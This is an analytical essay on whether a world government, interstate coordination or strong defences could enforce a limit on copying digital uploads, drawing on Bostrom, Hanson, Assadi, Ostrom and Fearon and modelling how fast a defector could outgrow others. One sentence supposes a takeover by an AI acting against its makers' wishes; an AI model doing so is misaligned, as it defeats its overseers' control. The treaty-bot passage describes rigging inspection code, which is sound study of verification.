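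His third condition is a strong defensive advantage, meaning that defending territory and resources takes much less effort than seizing them. In a world of small, well-defended states, no single power would rule, yet each state could limit copying at home and ignore its neighbours. If such a world is possible, Bostrom is wrong to say that only a singleton could control evolution, at least for a state willing to become a tiny part of the whole. His claim still holds for a worldwide limit, because well-defended states that wanted free copying would be equally safe from interference.

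The definition also excludes promises that members can withdraw, such as a treaty with an exit clause, because Bostrom says that a singleton must regulate its own affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise. The definition probably also excludes agreements on a single subject. If rival states enforced a strict limit on the number of copies but competed over everything else, they could still run each upload faster, lengthen its working day or replace parts of its mind with modules. The limit on copying might last for centuries while selection continued by other means. Preventing Bostrom's two futures therefore requires an authority with wide powers, but holding down the number of minds may not.

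Assadi finds it difficult to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future if all three of his conditions failed. He therefore suggests estimating a minimum probability for such a future by multiplying the chances that each condition will fail, given that the earlier ones have. Someone who puts the chance of a world government at 50 percent, of strong coordination without one at 40 percent, and of defensive advantage without either at 50 percent would multiply 0.5 by 0.6 by 0.5 to get 15 percent. Someone who was 80 percent confident at every step would get 0.8 percent. Assadi does not endorse any particular figures, but the method shows how confident a person has to be about several separate conditions before dismissing the danger.

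### Whether such an authority is likely to form

Bostrom thinks a singleton is at least plausible. Surveillance and lie detection could make one easier to build, and a series of disasters might persuade governments that a divided world was too dangerous. He warns against judging the idea by current international politics, and gives more weight to a long historical trend towards larger-scale cooperation.

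Assadi describes the same trend. Single cells came before sponges, and sponges before ant colonies and wolf packs. Bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to farming settlements, then to empires such as Rome, and then to a world economy dominated by one or a few superpowers. The next step would be a world government. Both writers cite Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* for this pattern, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Assadi also gives the obvious reply that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A trend towards fewer and larger powers could end with two powers rather than one.

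States might unite voluntarily. Assadi points out that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning, and he mentions Hanson's suggestion that national elites are merging into a global elite that might eventually become a kind of world government. But international bodies generally cannot use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold its help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is seeking a bomb, but losing technical aid would matter little to a state whose output was doubling every month.

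A new religion or ideology might create a single world authority even if existing institutions cannot. Assadi asks readers to imagine someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever control all of the Middle East and North Africa. That person would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and failed to foresee the rise of Islam. The example is a good reason to avoid confident predictions of disunity, though it gives no reason to expect the next such movement to care about copying.

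The other route is conquest after uneven growth. Industrialisation took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to 95. That seems too high. Britain's economy grew about seventeenfold relative to the rest of the world, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15 percent to about 75. Even such an enormous lead might not be enough for conquest. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. But if only one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might conquer the world without being unusually rich.

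Uploads could themselves produce the uneven growth. If a country with 15 percent of world output began copying freely and doubled its output every month while everyone else stood still, it would have about 96 percent after seven months. The defector would control any singleton that arose this way. Bostrom thinks that any stable singleton must control what happens inside it, so the new rulers might then limit copying to protect their position. But they would have won by copying freely, and the limit would suit them rather than the people they had overtaken. Assadi also notes, citing *Superintelligence*, that the power that takes over might be an AI acting against its makers' wishes.

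The most confident forecast of unity comes from *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden. Jebari and Adler argue that several major theories of international relations predict a world system of governance, meaning institutions that settle disputes, promote cooperation and reduce rivalry between great powers. Such a system could range from a close union of sovereign states to a single world state.

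The theories reach that conclusion by different routes. Realists think that states care above all about survival, and some argued after 1945 that nuclear weapons had made survival impossible without a common authority. James Burnham wrote in 1947 that the outcome would be either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, believes that people and nations will fight to be recognised as equals, and that only a world state could guarantee this recognition to everyone. He guesses that a world state will take about 200 years to form. Liberals expect trade, democracy and international institutions to bind countries together until war between them is practically impossible. In support of the liberal view, Jebari and Adler cite the growth of world trade from about 25 percent of global output in 1972 to about 63 percent in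 2022.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer rejects the prediction. He thinks that states use international institutions to pursue their own interests and will not surrender their independence to those institutions, and that oceans make it too hard for any one state to dominate the globe. Jebari and Adler reply that long-range drones, nuclear-powered fleets, satellites and cyber weapons have made oceans much less of a barrier. They leave his point about institutions to other liberal writers, although it matters more for a limit on copying, because an agreement to restrain one's own economy is the sort that a suspicious state would refuse or quietly break.

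Jebari and Adler write about human extinction, and their case applies poorly to uploads. A system that prevented wars would meet their definition even if every member copied as much as it liked. Their example of where the liberal path might lead is the European Union, which a member can leave, as Britain did in 2020. They also expect unification within a few centuries, if it comes at all, while the forecasts mentioned earlier put human uploads within a few decades. On those dates, copying would begin long before a world authority existed to limit it.

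### The dangers of succeeding

Bostrom concedes that a singleton could reduce some risks while increasing others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. He therefore treats whether anyone should now promote one as a separate question.

The tools that would help a world authority keep a limit would also help a tyrant. Assadi observes that an advanced AI could preserve a set of values indefinitely and enforce rules on behalf of whoever chose them, and that leaders who did not age would never need successors. Uploading would also let a dictator staff the police with copies of the most loyal officer. Dissidents could not flee abroad or hope for help from a foreign army. Even if such a regime lasted only a century, it might be worse than the low wages the limit was supposed to prevent.

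One reply is that a singleton need not put all its power in one place. Jebari and Adler describe a proposal by the political theorist Daniel Deudney for a world institution that would control nuclear weapons without becoming a world state. Several authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the weapons. A similar design for copying might let one body inspect computers, another judge offences and a third impose penalties, with none able to act alone. This would make abuse harder but enforcement slower, and the delay could be harmful if a defector's population doubled in days.

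The legal scholar Ilya Somin raises an objection that applies even to a democratic world government. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), he argues that people harmed by such a government could not "vote with their feet" by leaving, and that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would understand a world government even less. Uploads would lose especially much without the option to leave, because software can move between countries more easily than human migrants can. Yet a worldwide limit on copying works by removing that option, since if uploads could move somewhere with looser rules, so could the people who wanted to copy them. A minimal singleton could at most offer free movement between places that differed in everything except the limit.

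Hanson has long thought that a world government is likely eventually, because people are so keen to decide their future together. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he says he has feared that such a government might decay, destroy civilisation by its own choices or forbid anyone to settle other planets. He does not find this urgent with existing forms of government, since they seem unable to manage a whole world and would probably not last long if they tried. One reader agreed that the prospect was remote, and claimed that the United Nations, NATO and the European Union were all getting weaker.

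More recently, Hanson has come to fear a world government that works well. He has long advocated a system called futarchy, in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If futarchy made world government competent, the results would depend on the goals chosen. A government tasked with preserving itself and keeping its residents happy might block any rival while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson adds that weak government may be a large part of why the past had so much competition, which kept cultures well adapted. With less competition, cultures could drift into dysfunction. But he admits that he can think of no more promising remedy than stronger governance directed at the right goal.

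Hanson and Bostrom both focus on a singleton's lack of competitors. Bostrom welcomes it because rivals could otherwise punish a society for giving its members pleasant lives, while Hanson fears it because a society with no rivals to compare itself with may not notice its mistakes. If a world authority set the limit on copying far too low, people could not see the error by looking at a neighbouring country that thrived under a higher limit. Bostrom's permission for experiments would partly meet this objection, since the authority could let regions try different limits under a common ceiling and compare the results. But no region could test a limit above the ceiling, and the authority would still be the only judge of the results.

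### How much control the danger calls for

The outcomes Bostrom fears may be less bad than they sound, because breeders of uploads would have strong reason to prefer minds that enjoyed constant work. That does not fully answer Bostrom, who would also regret the loss of the variety of things people now do for their own sake.

The end state might also be temporary. Once uploads had turned all the matter within reach into efficient computers, extra work would bring them little, and they could spend their time as they liked. This assumes they still wanted anything besides work and did not need to keep working to defend themselves against hostile neighbours.

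A world authority that set out to preserve "what matters" would also have to settle disputes about whether an upload would be conscious at all and how much leisure or individuality a good life needs. A limit on copying is easier to define, because inspectors can in principle count running minds without a theory of consciousness. But the number of minds is only a rough guide to the quality of their lives, and the authority could keep the number low while the lives got worse.

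Finally, an authority might be able to tolerate a few forbidden copies and act only if they became common, much as police reduce drunk driving without ending it. Whether that would be safe depends on how fast the forbidden copies spread. Suppose one mind in a million belongs to a more efficient type, and the authority will step in when that share reaches one in a hundred. If the type grows by 1 percent a month relative to everyone else, that will take about 77 years, which is long enough to notice the change, argue about it and build new institutions. If it doubles relative to everyone else each month, it will take just over 13 months, and an authority that needed two years to agree on a response would be too late.

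## The case that separate powers could keep a limit

Assadi thinks a world government could hold competition back, but so could either of two conditions that leave power divided. If states coordinated closely enough to enforce common rules, they could sustain a global limit on copying. If defence became so much easier than attack that each state could ignore its rivals, a state could sustain a local limit.

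### The chance that all three conditions fail

Assadi's minimum probability for an evolutionary future assumes that competition is bound to win once all three conditions fail. He writes it as a product:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi offers no estimate, but suppose for illustration that someone puts the three terms at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The product is 0.294, so that person should think an evolutionary future at least 29 percent likely. This is a minimum because meeting a condition only makes it possible to choose the future. A world government, for example, could still let uploads copy themselves freely.

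The calculation also assumes that people survive long enough for competition to shape their future. If the same person thought there was a 10 percent chance that humanity would first die out or lose control to AI, Assadi would multiply the 29 percent by 0.9, which gives about 26 percent. Someone who was only 80 percent sure that competition would win once all three conditions had failed should reduce the original 29 percent to about 24.

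The formula covers unchosen futures of every kind, including a race to settle space that doesn't involve uploads, so none of these figures is the probability that a limit on copying would fail. A world could keep its limit and still end up with a future nobody wanted, or its people could deliberately choose unlimited copying, which Hanson would welcome.

### Rules without a ruler

Guive Assadi's case for coordination starts from the work of Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate in economics, who showed that people who share a resource can manage it themselves. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that they would ruin a shared pasture unless a government managed it or divided it into private plots. But villagers in Switzerland and Japan have looked after common land for centuries by watching and punishing one another, and Turkish fishers have done something similar at sea. In the Hear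 This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi suggested that people might one day decide in the same way which kinds of digital minds anyone could make.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight features that long-lasting arrangements of this sort tended to share. The table applies each to a worldwide limit on copying.

| Ostrom's condition | What it would mean for copying |
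|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Members would need a list of everyone able to copy. Large computing centres are easier to list than people who hold a stolen backup. |
| Rules that suit local conditions | A country short of workers would want a higher quota than one with high unemployment. |
| A say in the rules for those who live under them | States could vote on quotas. Giving uploads a vote is harder, because each extra copy might bring an extra vote. |
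| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Members could inspect one another's computers, or hire inspectors and dismiss the bad ones. |
| Penalties that start small and rise | A mild first penalty is fair to someone who made an honest mistake, but gives a deliberate cheat time to multiply. |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | A tribunal might have days to decide whether a restarted backup counted as a second running instance. |
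| Freedom from interference by outside governments | States have no government above them. Firms and towns that ran their own schemes would need their state's consent. |
| Several layers of organisation for larger systems | Firms, countries and regional bodies could each police their own members, but the top layer would have nothing above it. |

Copying fits some of these conditions quite well. If running many uploads took enormous computing centres, fewer states might be able to do it than there are households in a Swiss village, and each would have a strong interest in what the others were doing.

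Penalties fit much less well. When villagers catch someone overfishing, they can fine him and let the fish recover. Fining someone for making an illicit copy would not reduce the number of copies, and the copy is a mind with its own interests. The authorities would have to either switch it off, which many people would regard as killing it, or let it run and subtract it from the offender's future quota. The second option is kinder, but it would not deter an offender who expected to be too powerful to punish by then.

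Ostrom's commons were also small, and each lay inside a single country, so the villagers could call on courts and police if a quarrel turned violent. They also depended on the shared resource for a living. A fisher expelled by his neighbours would lose his income, but a state expelled from an agreement on copying would be free to copy. Expulsion would hurt the state only if the remaining members also stopped trading with it, and only while it still needed the trade.

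The same difficulty affects Assadi's more modern example, eBay ratings, which let strangers trade across borders without relying on foreign police. Sellers protect their ratings because they want more customers. A state that expected to outgrow all its partners within a year would have little reason to care what they thought of it.

### Why sensible leaders might fail to agree

Unlike villagers who keep an old custom, states would first have to agree on a rule. On this problem, Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational leaders ever go to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to predict the result and divide the spoils accordingly without fighting.

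If two states both disliked the world that unrestricted copying would create, they could bargain over uploads much as states can bargain to avoid a war. For example, states A and B might dispute something worth 100. Each would lose 10 by fighting, and both think A has a 60 percent chance of winning everything. A can therefore expect 50 from a war (60 minus 10), and B can expect 30 (40 minus 10). Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. In a similar bargain over uploads, the likely winner of a race would get a larger quota in return for not racing.

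Fearon identified two main obstacles to such bargains, both of which can arise even when all sides are rational. One is private information. Suppose A has secrets that make it think its chance of winning is 80 percent, while B thinks A's chance is only 40 percent. A will refuse anything below 70, and B will refuse to give up more than 50, so no division satisfies them both. They could settle the disagreement by revealing what they know, but they might lose their advantage by doing so. In Assadi's example, the United States would like its rivals to know that its nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack, but not where the weapons are. A state that had found a much cheaper way to run uploads would be in a similar position, because it could prove that it would win a copying race only by showing its rivals how to catch up.

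The other obstacle is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. If A receives 60 percent of the disputed territory, it may use the added strength to take the rest. Quotas for uploads carry the same risk, because uploads do useful work, possibly including weapons research. If A could run 600,000 uploads and B only 400,000, A's lead might grow every year, and no court could stop A from then breaking the agreement. B might prefer to race immediately, while its chance of winning was still 40 percent. Equal quotas would remove this fear, but A might then think it was giving up too much.

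Leaders also make plain mistakes. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the governments of Germany, Russia and Austria had understood that they were starting a total war. Better forecasts, perhaps from AI advisers, could prevent some such mistakes.

Prosperity might also help preserve a limit. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the rich have less reason to risk what they have to gain more. Assadi says two people with a thousand dollars each might fight over the two thousand, but two billionaires would gain little happiness by doubling their money and could lose their lives. A limit on copying that kept incomes high might therefore make people more reluctant to endanger the limit, while free copying would fill the world with uploads near subsistence, who would value an extra dollar highly. But Assadi warns that this attitude to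 money is part of present human psychology and could change. Lenders choosing whom to copy might well look for people who never feel they have enough.

### Making promises that hold

Some remedies address private information. Most countries let the Red Cross work on their territory during a war because they trust it not to spy for the enemy, and Assadi imagines a corps of weapons inspectors with the same reputation. Cryptography might reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a state might prove that it was running no more uploads than its quota allowed without disclosing what they were working on. The proof would cover only the computers the state had declared. A reliable lie detector would help leaders prove their intentions, but nobody has built one.

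Assadi's most practical suggestion for the commitment problem is a deposit. The political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should pay large sums into escrow, where a third party would hold the money and keep it if the country broke the rules. This avoids having to collect a fine from an unwilling government. Assadi sees a partial precedent in the joint commission that Iran and the United States set up after the Iranian revolution to settle claims against each other, which were paid from frozen Iranian assets. He thinks it processed more than 90 percent of the claims. However, the commission compensated people for past losses, while a deposit on copying would have to prevent a future breach.

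Growth as fast as Bostrom and Hanson imagine would make it difficult for a deposit to deter a breach. Suppose a state produces 1 unit a month and deposits 12, a full year's output. It then breaks the limit, and its output doubles every month. The extra output is 1 in the first month, 3 in the second, 7 in the third and 15 in the fourth. The total is 26, more than twice the deposit. Unless its partners could stop it within about three months, the state could gain more than it forfeited. A deposit would deter much better if hardware shortages kept growth slow, or if the breach were small.

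The parties would also need a trusted holder for the money. Software can already hold money and release it automatically when conditions are met, although Assadi notes that criminals such as ransomware gangs have so far been the main users. The software would still need a way to detect violations. For a peace treaty, he imagines a program that checks the news to see whether troops have crossed a border, but illicit copying inside a sealed building would not be in the news.

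A more ambitious proposal is the treaty bot, a robot that rivals design together and then leave to enforce their agreement. To limit copying, it might be a device inside every large computer that shuts down any upload above the quota. A state that wanted to break the agreement would first have to defeat the device.

However, each side might build in a weakness that only it knew about. Assadi describes the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks harmless to expert readers but is designed to malfunction. The 2015 task, set with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was to write a program to help inspectors confirm that an object due for dismantling really was a nuclear weapon. The winner altered the amount of data that the program compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass the test. A country using that program could have claimed credit for destroying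 weapons it still had. A party could similarly rig a device that counted uploads so that it recorded two running copies as one. Some programming languages allow engineers to prove mathematically what a program will do. Such a proof might have defeated the winning trick, but the parties could still misunderstand what it covered.

A treaty bot would also need to be strong enough to overcome a state that resisted it. If it could shut down a great power's computers against that state's will, it would closely resemble a world government with a single law.

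Some writers hope that future AI systems will solve the commitment problem for themselves. If two programs could read each other's code, each could check that the other would keep its word, and each could rewrite itself so that it could not break its own. Assadi is not convinced, because today's machine learning systems are about as hard to interpret as brains, and better technology may help liars as much as inspectors. The problem is acute for uploads, because engineers could make them without understanding how they work. A rival with a complete copy of an upload's code could not tell from it whether the upload meant to keep a promise. The rival might run the copy in simulated situations to see what it did, but even a trustworthy negotiator might lose office the following year.

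### What a strong defence would protect

States that cannot trust one another may still be able to keep one another out. Assadi's historical example is the Andaman Islanders, hunter-gatherers in the Indian Ocean. Farming societies took over nearly all the good land on the major continents, but for thousands of years they could not reach the most isolated islands, so the islanders did not have to compete with them. In the interview, he applied the idea to digital minds, saying that if each state had a bomb that could destroy the world, none would dare to attack another, and each could set its own rules about which minds people could make.

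Whether such protection would last depends on how it works. Suppose that defending a territory takes a tenth of the forces needed to conquer it. In the earlier example, two powers start with equal output, and one doubles its output every month by copying freely while the other doubles every two months under a limit. If both spend the same share of output on their forces, the free copier will have ten times its neighbour's forces, enough to conquer it, in less than seven months. If defence takes a thousandth of the forces needed for attack, the limited power is safe for about 20 months, and if it takes a millionth, for about 40.

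A fixed advantage in defence therefore protects the limited power for surprisingly little time against a rival whose economy keeps doubling. The limited power would be safe for good only if its rival's growth stopped before the advantage ran out, or if its protection did not depend on the attacker's size. A bomb that could destroy the world might provide such protection, as long as the larger power never learned to disable it. The ocean also seemed to provide it until outsiders built better ships. A society of uploads that copy freely could put far more researchers to work on overcoming a defence than its neighbour could put to work on maintaining it.

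Assadi has no firm view on whether technology will eventually favour attack or defence. In space, defenders might see an attacker coming from far away, but a small, fast projectile could badly damage a planet, and the victim might not know who fired it. He also mentions that the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, but only in tens of billions of years. That could matter for civilisation's very distant future, but it would not help a government worried about copying now.

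Even a perfect defence would protect only a local limit. It would keep out a neighbour's army but not cheap work done by that neighbour's uploads, and anyone who wanted to make copies could move there. If the neighbour's uploads lived in misery, people in the first country could do little except refuse to trade.

Peace would not prevent the free copiers from gaining ground either. Assadi conceded in the interview that if violence were banned and whoever reached a star first could keep it, the people most obsessed with grabbing stars might still end up with most of them. On Earth, a country that limited copying could keep its own land and mines but lose the competition for everything not yet owned, from seabed minerals to orbits for solar panels.

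### Copying now and stopping later

A society might avoid being left behind by postponing its restraint. Assadi traces this idea to the researcher Carl Shulman, who proposed it for space settlement in 2012, and to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who developed it in 2013. As Assadi explained on Hear This Idea, Shulman thought that settlers who wanted to fill space with happy lives need not lose to settlers who wanted only to expand. They could expand about as fast, since remembering their aim should slow them down very little, and pursue that aim once nobody could take their territory.

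Brian Tomasik quotes Christiano's version at length in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) and then questions it. Christiano observed that anyone with long-term aims, whether generous or selfish, has the same reasons to survive and gather resources first. Selection should therefore favour patience rather than selfishness, just as patient investors eventually own more than investors who spend their returns. He thought this had not happened in the past because most creatures pursue what they want immediately, so those that want power get it and those that want to help others spend their resources on helping.

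Uploads might be better suited to this strategy than people are, because their copies would share their values. Hanson expected this to defeat voluntary restraint, but it would also let a family that is determined to eventually stop copying pass that determination on. The potential reward is large. In the example of the two powers, the one that limits copying has 1.5 percent of total output after a year, but it would have half if it had copied as fast as its rival.

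Tomasik accepts that some patient altruists might survive this kind of competition, but he doubts they would win. Companies, armies and rich families already plan strategically, and he cannot see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace them. This is a stronger objection to Christiano, who expected patient people to gain influence, than to Shulman, whose settlers only have to keep pace. Tomasik also points out that selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would be patient too. Uploads do not age, so many of them might expect to live that long. Selection for patience would then favour uploads who plan ahead, including those who plan to keep copying forever.

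He adds that values drift even when selection is weak. Most changes in people's beliefs in modern times have had little to do with who had more children. Faithful copying does not prevent this drift, because each copy keeps learning and arguing after it starts. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand years of experience during a one-year race in which to reconsider its plan to stop.

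Tomasik is generally wary of theoretical arguments for dramatic change, since it is often easy to make an equally convincing argument for the opposite result. He would start by assuming that the mix of selfish and altruistic people among the powerful will stay roughly as it is. The same caution applies to Hanson's and Bostrom's forecasts, which also rest mainly on theory.

Patient people with decent aims would compete with others who are just as patient but have terrible aims. Neil Crawford (2024) models this in *Should we expect the future to be good?* with the replicator equation, a standard formula in which a group's share of the population rises when the group grows faster than average and falls when it grows more slowly. In one case, people who care about the distant future and have broadly humane values start as 1 percent of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at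 0.2 percent and grow at 1.8, and everyone else grows at 1. The humane group's share rises to just over 20 percent, then shrinks as the fanatics overtake it.

Crawford chose these rates for illustration, and he thinks it implausible that any fanatical group would stay ahead permanently. His humane group might also gain influence by cooperating with others. But he argues that fanatics are more willing to ignore moral constraints, and that could be an advantage in a copying race. A society that meant to treat uploads well in the end would presumably refuse to torture them into obedience now, so it would not compete quite as hard as a rival without such scruples.

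While the race lasts, a society that follows this strategy has no limit on copying, since it makes as many copies as its rivals do. Its wages fall as far as theirs, and its uploads have as little free time. It still plans to introduce a limit later, which may be valuable if the aim is a good distant future, but the plan doesn't protect anyone from low wages in the meantime.

The plan also depends on a time when it is safe to stop. Suppose two powers dislike the race and intend to give it up once they are secure. As long as neither can defend itself against a larger neighbour, each is secure only after the other has stopped, so both keep copying. However long they wait, they would still need an enforceable agreement or a strong defensive advantage to stop safely, and if they had either at the start, they would not need to race.

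Stopping would be awkward even then, because the copies would already exist. Suppose copying had increased the number of contract lawyers from 1,000 to 44,400 and cut their wage from 100 a day to 15, as in the worked example of Hanson's argument. A ban on further copies would leave the wage at 15. To restore it to 100, the society would have to persuade 43,400 lawyers to stop practising and find a way to support them. Supporting them might be cheap if, as Hanson estimates, the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed. At a thousandth of their former speed, the retired lawyers would need hardware costing only about 434 a day in total, while each remaining lawyer would earn 100 a day. But the retired lawyers would have to accept that almost three years would pass outside for every day they experienced. If each upload had a vote, the lawyers being asked to retire would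 make up nearly 98 percent of the lawyers voting on the plan.

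## How much a defector would gain, and how quickly

If breaking a limit on copying added one percentage point to a country's growth rate, its neighbours could ignore the breach for a generation, but if it doubled the country's output every month, they would have a few months to respond. Most writers who are pessimistic about limits expect something close to the faster pace.

### From 1 percent of the world economy to half

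Suppose a defector starts with a share s0 of world output while everyone else keeps to the limit, and both sides grow at constant rates. If the defector's growth rate is higher by d, its share at time t is

s(t) = s0·e^(dt) / (1 − s0 + s0·e^(dt))

The top of the fraction is the defector's output and the bottom is the whole world's, after dividing both by the growth that the two sides have in common. Only the difference in growth rates appears, so a defector with a given lead in growth gains no faster on a stagnant world than on a booming one. Setting the share to one half and solving for time gives

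t = ln((1 − s0) / s0) / d

A defector that starts with 1 percent of the economy draws level with everyone else once it has grown 99-fold relative to them. The time this takes in years is ln 99, or about 4.6, divided by the difference in continuous annual growth rates. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, says that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, a growth rate of 0.046 a year. If the defector's economy doubles every month, its growth rate is 8.32 a year. The difference is 8.27, so the defector draws level in about 6.7 months. If the defector instead grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, drawing level takes about 460 years.

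Starting smaller would not delay the fast defector much. If it began with 0.1 percent of world output instead of 1 percent, it would need just over three more doublings and would catch up after ten months.

After five years, the slow defector's share of the world economy would rise from 1 percent to 1.05 percent, and its output would be about 5 percent larger than if it had kept to the limit. A trade sanction that reduced its output by 5 percent would cancel the gain. The fast defector's share would reach 10 percent after three and a half months, and sanctions on that scale would hardly matter to it.

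### Where the monthly figure comes from

Factories today can build machines quickly, but they cannot build the people who operate them. Suppose, for illustration, that output is proportional to machines^0.4 × workers^0.6. Doubling only the machines raises output by 32 percent, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that factories in an upload economy could make labour as fast as they make other capital, so the economy could grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. He also expects stronger competition and a larger role for computers to speed growth, but thinks running minds faster would add little.

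He bases his estimate of a doubling time of a few weeks on how long today's factories take to turn out their own mass in products, and on the historical trend, in which farming societies grew faster than foragers and industrial societies grew faster still. That trend includes only two jumps in growth rate, which is not much to extrapolate from. The factory figure is firmer, but a workshop that produces its own weight in weeks also depends on mines, power stations and buildings, which take longer to reproduce.

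*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes them. The essay estimates how fast an economy could grow once it could manufacture its own workers, though it considers AI and robots rather than uploads. It starts from US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, then adds the equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. From these it calculates the fastest growth the whole system could sustain with today's production methods. The table gives its results for factories that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance. The last column applies the share formula to those results, assuming that everyone else still doubles every 15 years.

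| What the estimate allows for | Doubling time | Time for a defector to go from 1 percent to half |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 10 months | 5.7 years |
| Cost of robots and computers as well | 11 months | 6.2 years |
| Costlier mining and energy as well | 12 months | 7.0 years |
| Waits for delivery and construction as well | 14 months | 8.5 years |
| Consumption of part of the output as well | 26 months | 16.8 years |

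Even if labour were free and no machine ever stopped, the doubling time would be six months. Monthly doubling would therefore need production methods far better than today's. Rapid progress might lead to such methods, and the essay presents its figures as conservative because they leave out improvements beyond automation. It also lists a 2001 paper by Hanson among the estimates that agree with a doubling time of about a year, so his later figure implies much faster growth than his earlier one.

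Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay, estimates that economies would at first double in about a year after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Its author would bet against monthly doubling, though a later note treats very fast growth as more plausible. In one example, a single company owns $1 trillion of physical capital and wants more than the $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. It would need nine doublings, which would take nine months at Hanson's monthly pace or nine years at one doubling a year. The slower pace would give a government far more time to notice and intervene.

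A doubling time of one or two years seems the better assumption for a defector with a mature upload economy. Catching up would then take most of a decade or longer. Other countries could use that time to hold inquiries, negotiate and build up their forces, but a limit meant to last for centuries would still be in danger of failing.

### What would slow a defector down

The first defector would lack a mature upload economy, and its most immediate problem would be hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that one upload running at human speed would need between 10,000 and 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. Renting 20,000 of them costs about $40,000 an hour, while a senior professional costs about $200 an hour. These numbers are rough, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most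 of the appendices behind them while working with the author.

By the essay's estimates, the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 100 million H100s at the end of 2027, enough to run only about 5,000 uploads. The stock is expected to grow two and a half times during that year, so even a defector that controlled every chip could not keep doubling its uploads every month for long.

The cost of running an upload would have to fall about 200-fold to match the professional's pay. If it halved every two to three years, that would take 15 to 23 years. The forecasts mentioned earlier put human uploads a few decades away, so hardware may be cheap enough by then. A great deal of it might also be installed already. A defector that took over data centres built for other software could fill them with copies of its uploads within days. After that, it would have to wait for factories to make more hardware.

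Running each upload faster might not make up for a shortage of chips. The chips simulating a brain have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, which would limit an upload to about five times human speed with current connections between chips. The uploads Hanson describes typically run a thousand times faster than people, so they would need a different kind of hardware.

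Uploads that did physical work would also need robot bodies. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot production doubles about every three years, and output cannot rise much above that trend until new factories open. Humanoid robot production is currently limited to about 500,000 a year by the supply of one component, the high-precision reducer. Uploads could do desk work without robots, but desk work alone cannot build new factories.

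Energy would be a longer-lasting constraint. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that building enough capital to quadruple the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. Relying on solar power and batteries at the costs expected for 2030 would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18. Construction delays also matter more as growth speeds up. In an economy that doubled every month, materials tied up in a half-built factory for three months would miss three doublings, so the finished factory would have to be worth eight times as much as the materials to justify the wait.

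Learning each new trade on the job would also take time because, as Hanson notes, an early upload's colleagues would mostly be ordinary humans. The machinery around it would run at human speed too, so even an upload that could read a textbook in a minute would have to wait for its colleagues and equipment.

Finding uses for so many workers would also take time. In the earlier lawyer example, 44 times as many lawyers earned less than seven times as much in total, so a defector would have to spread its copies across many trades, which might have to reorganise to use them. In *Human life in a post-AGI world*, the economist Tyler Cowen notes that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. He expects absorbing strong AI to take less time than that, but more than a year or two. Even two years would be longer than Hanson's whole age of uploads. A defector could avoid some of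 the delay by founding new firms staffed entirely by uploads, which would have no existing practices to change.

Hanson expects that, to offset the sameness of copies, members of a million-copy family will try hard to differ from one another and employers will build teams from people who think in different ways. Such teams require many originals. If the limit also restricted scanning, an illegal copier might have only a handful of people to choose from and would be unable to enter trades that suited none of them.

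### What losing trade would cost

Countries that kept the limit could refuse to trade with one that broke it, and no country makes everything it needs. Forethought gives the example of semiconductors, which are made in steps across several countries, and imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third. If that happened to the defector alone, and its growth rate later recovered, the formula implies that a defector that doubled every month would make up the loss in about seven weeks. One that doubled every 14 months would need two years, and one that grew only a percentage point faster than the rest would need 110 years.

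An embargo would do more damage if it kept growth low, and a country that could not buy chips might be unable to expand its upload population at all. A defector's small size could also slow its growth. Forethought considers a pattern in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, because the economy turns output into more labour. Under that pattern, a defector with 1 unit of output would grow more slowly than a coalition with 99 units unless it got 99 times as much growth from each unit. Forethought concludes that one country could outgrow a world that traded without it only if it started with more than half of world output. But a coalition that strictly limited copying would give up much of this accelerating growth, unless other software supplied the labour.

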